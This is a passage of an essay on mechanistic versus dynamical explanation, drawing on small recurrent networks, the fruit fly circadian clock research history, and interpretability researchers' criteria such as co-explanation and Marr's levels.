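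Description length can help answer either question, but it has to be measured over the set of networks the question is about. A drift rate and a connection strength may take equally many bits to describe for one network. But if a hundred networks share a drift rate and differ in their wiring, the description needs to include the rate only once and the wiring a hundred times.

The connection strengths help answer both questions. If a loop has n connections and an even number of them are inhibitory, its slowest eigenvalue is the nth root of the product of all n connection strengths, minus 1. All three networks have such a loop, and the root is 0.99 in each. This fact about the wiring explains the shared delay just as well as the eigenvalue does, so a mechanist can sometimes explain shared behaviour by finding a pattern that different wirings have in common. Ross's neurons are a harder case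 for mechanists because their channels have no obvious pattern of this kind.

### A clock that needed both

Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, argue for combining the two kinds of work. Researchers first take a system apart and then put it back together in equations whose terms correspond to its parts and what they do. Bechtel and Abrahamsen call the result a dynamic mechanistic explanation, and their main example is the fruit fly's daily clock.

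Ronald Konopka found mutant flies whose daily rhythm was shorter, longer or absent, and traced all three kinds to one gene, *per*. In 1990, Hardin, Hall and Rosbash showed that the gene's messenger RNA and its protein rise and fall daily, with the protein about eight hours behind. They proposed that the protein enters the cell's nucleus and suppresses its own gene. A person can work through this loop mentally and see that the levels might oscillate, but not whether the oscillation will last. Simulations of a general model of such loops had given conflicting answers about how many repressor molecules must act together for the oscillation to last. The model's author concluded that two or three were enough, but in later simulations it lasted only with more than nine.

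In 1995, Albert Goldbeter used five equations to show that the proposed fly clock could sustain a 24-hour rhythm with plausible parameter values. The terms in the equations represent processes such as making the RNA, breaking down the protein and moving it into the nucleus. Changing the maximum rate at which the protein breaks down moved the period between 19.3 and 64 hours, which suggested how some of Konopka's mutants might arise. Goldbeter needed both the parts and the equations of motion to explain how a damaged part changes the rhythm.

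However, the proposed circuit was wrong. The protein lacks the region it would need to attach to DNA, and over the next decade researchers found many more parts, including ones that complete the loop. Goldbeter's model had still produced the right rhythm, so matching a system's dynamics is weak evidence that a model has the right parts.

Stepp and colleagues offer a model of daily rhythms that contains none of these parts. In their simulations, one system follows a second system that represents daylight, and delayed feedback makes the first run ahead of the second. When they replace the daylight signal with constant darkness, the rhythm breaks down abruptly or gradually, depending on how strongly the two systems were connected, and real organisms show both patterns. The model may help explain why so many organisms, even slime moulds, anticipate regular events. But it can't explain Konopka's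 flies, because it has no gene to mutate.

### How interpretability researchers have taken up the question

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it identifies a step-by-step causal chain, rather than statistical correlations or general laws. But they also say that appealing to general laws can make one explanation better than another. These positions are compatible if a law can add to a causal chain but not replace it. A drift law would then presumably qualify if it were derived from a network's weights, but not if it were only observed by watching many networks run.

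Several of their virtues have formulas. Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation gives to data that nobody had when they devised it, which is close to being predictive. Co-explanation suits the question of why networks fail together:

co-explanation = log [P(all the observations) / product of P(each observation)],

where each probability assumes that the explanation is true. Suppose failure delays fall into ten equally likely ranges. If an explanation holds that three networks share a drift rate but doesn't give the rate, the probability of each observed delay is 1/10, and the probability of all three together is also 1/10 instead of 1/1,000. Its co-explanation is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Three circuit accounts with exact strengths predict every delay with certainty, so their co-explanation is 0, but they are more accurate, with a probability of 1 for the observations instead of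 1/10. Which one is better depends on how much weight one gives each virtue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that current methods often neglect co-explanation, along with simplicity, unification and general laws.

Another approach is to assign explanations to different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Hu and colleagues cite Marr when they recommend looking for what stays the same across conditions and implementations. In some language models, for instance, a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed.

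A circuit explanation can be more general than a dynamical one, so dynamical explanations don't belong on a higher level. The stable explanation in those language models is a circuit explanation. The rule about loops is also a claim about wiring, and it holds for loops of any length. A list of every fixed point and eigenvalue in one trained network is a dynamical explanation, but it may apply to no other network.

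Hu and colleagues treat the different questions as stages of one investigation, which researchers can revisit in any order. At one stage, researchers test whether the network uses the information that a probe can read from it. At another, they test whether a part that matters does the job they propose for it. At a third, they study how the parts' jobs depend on one another and what stays the same in other networks, and the results can lead them to go back and choose different parts. Hu and colleagues don't score any of these stages, so their proposal is more useful for choosing the next experiment than for ranking two finished explanations.

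For the small memories, the next experiment would be to weaken a connection instead of cutting it. Reducing one connection from 0.99 to 0.90 shortens the failure delay from 69 to about 7 in the single unit but only to about 17 in the ring, because the ring's other two connections keep their strength. The rule about loops predicts this difference, but neither the shared eigenvalue of the intact networks nor a diagram without strengths does.
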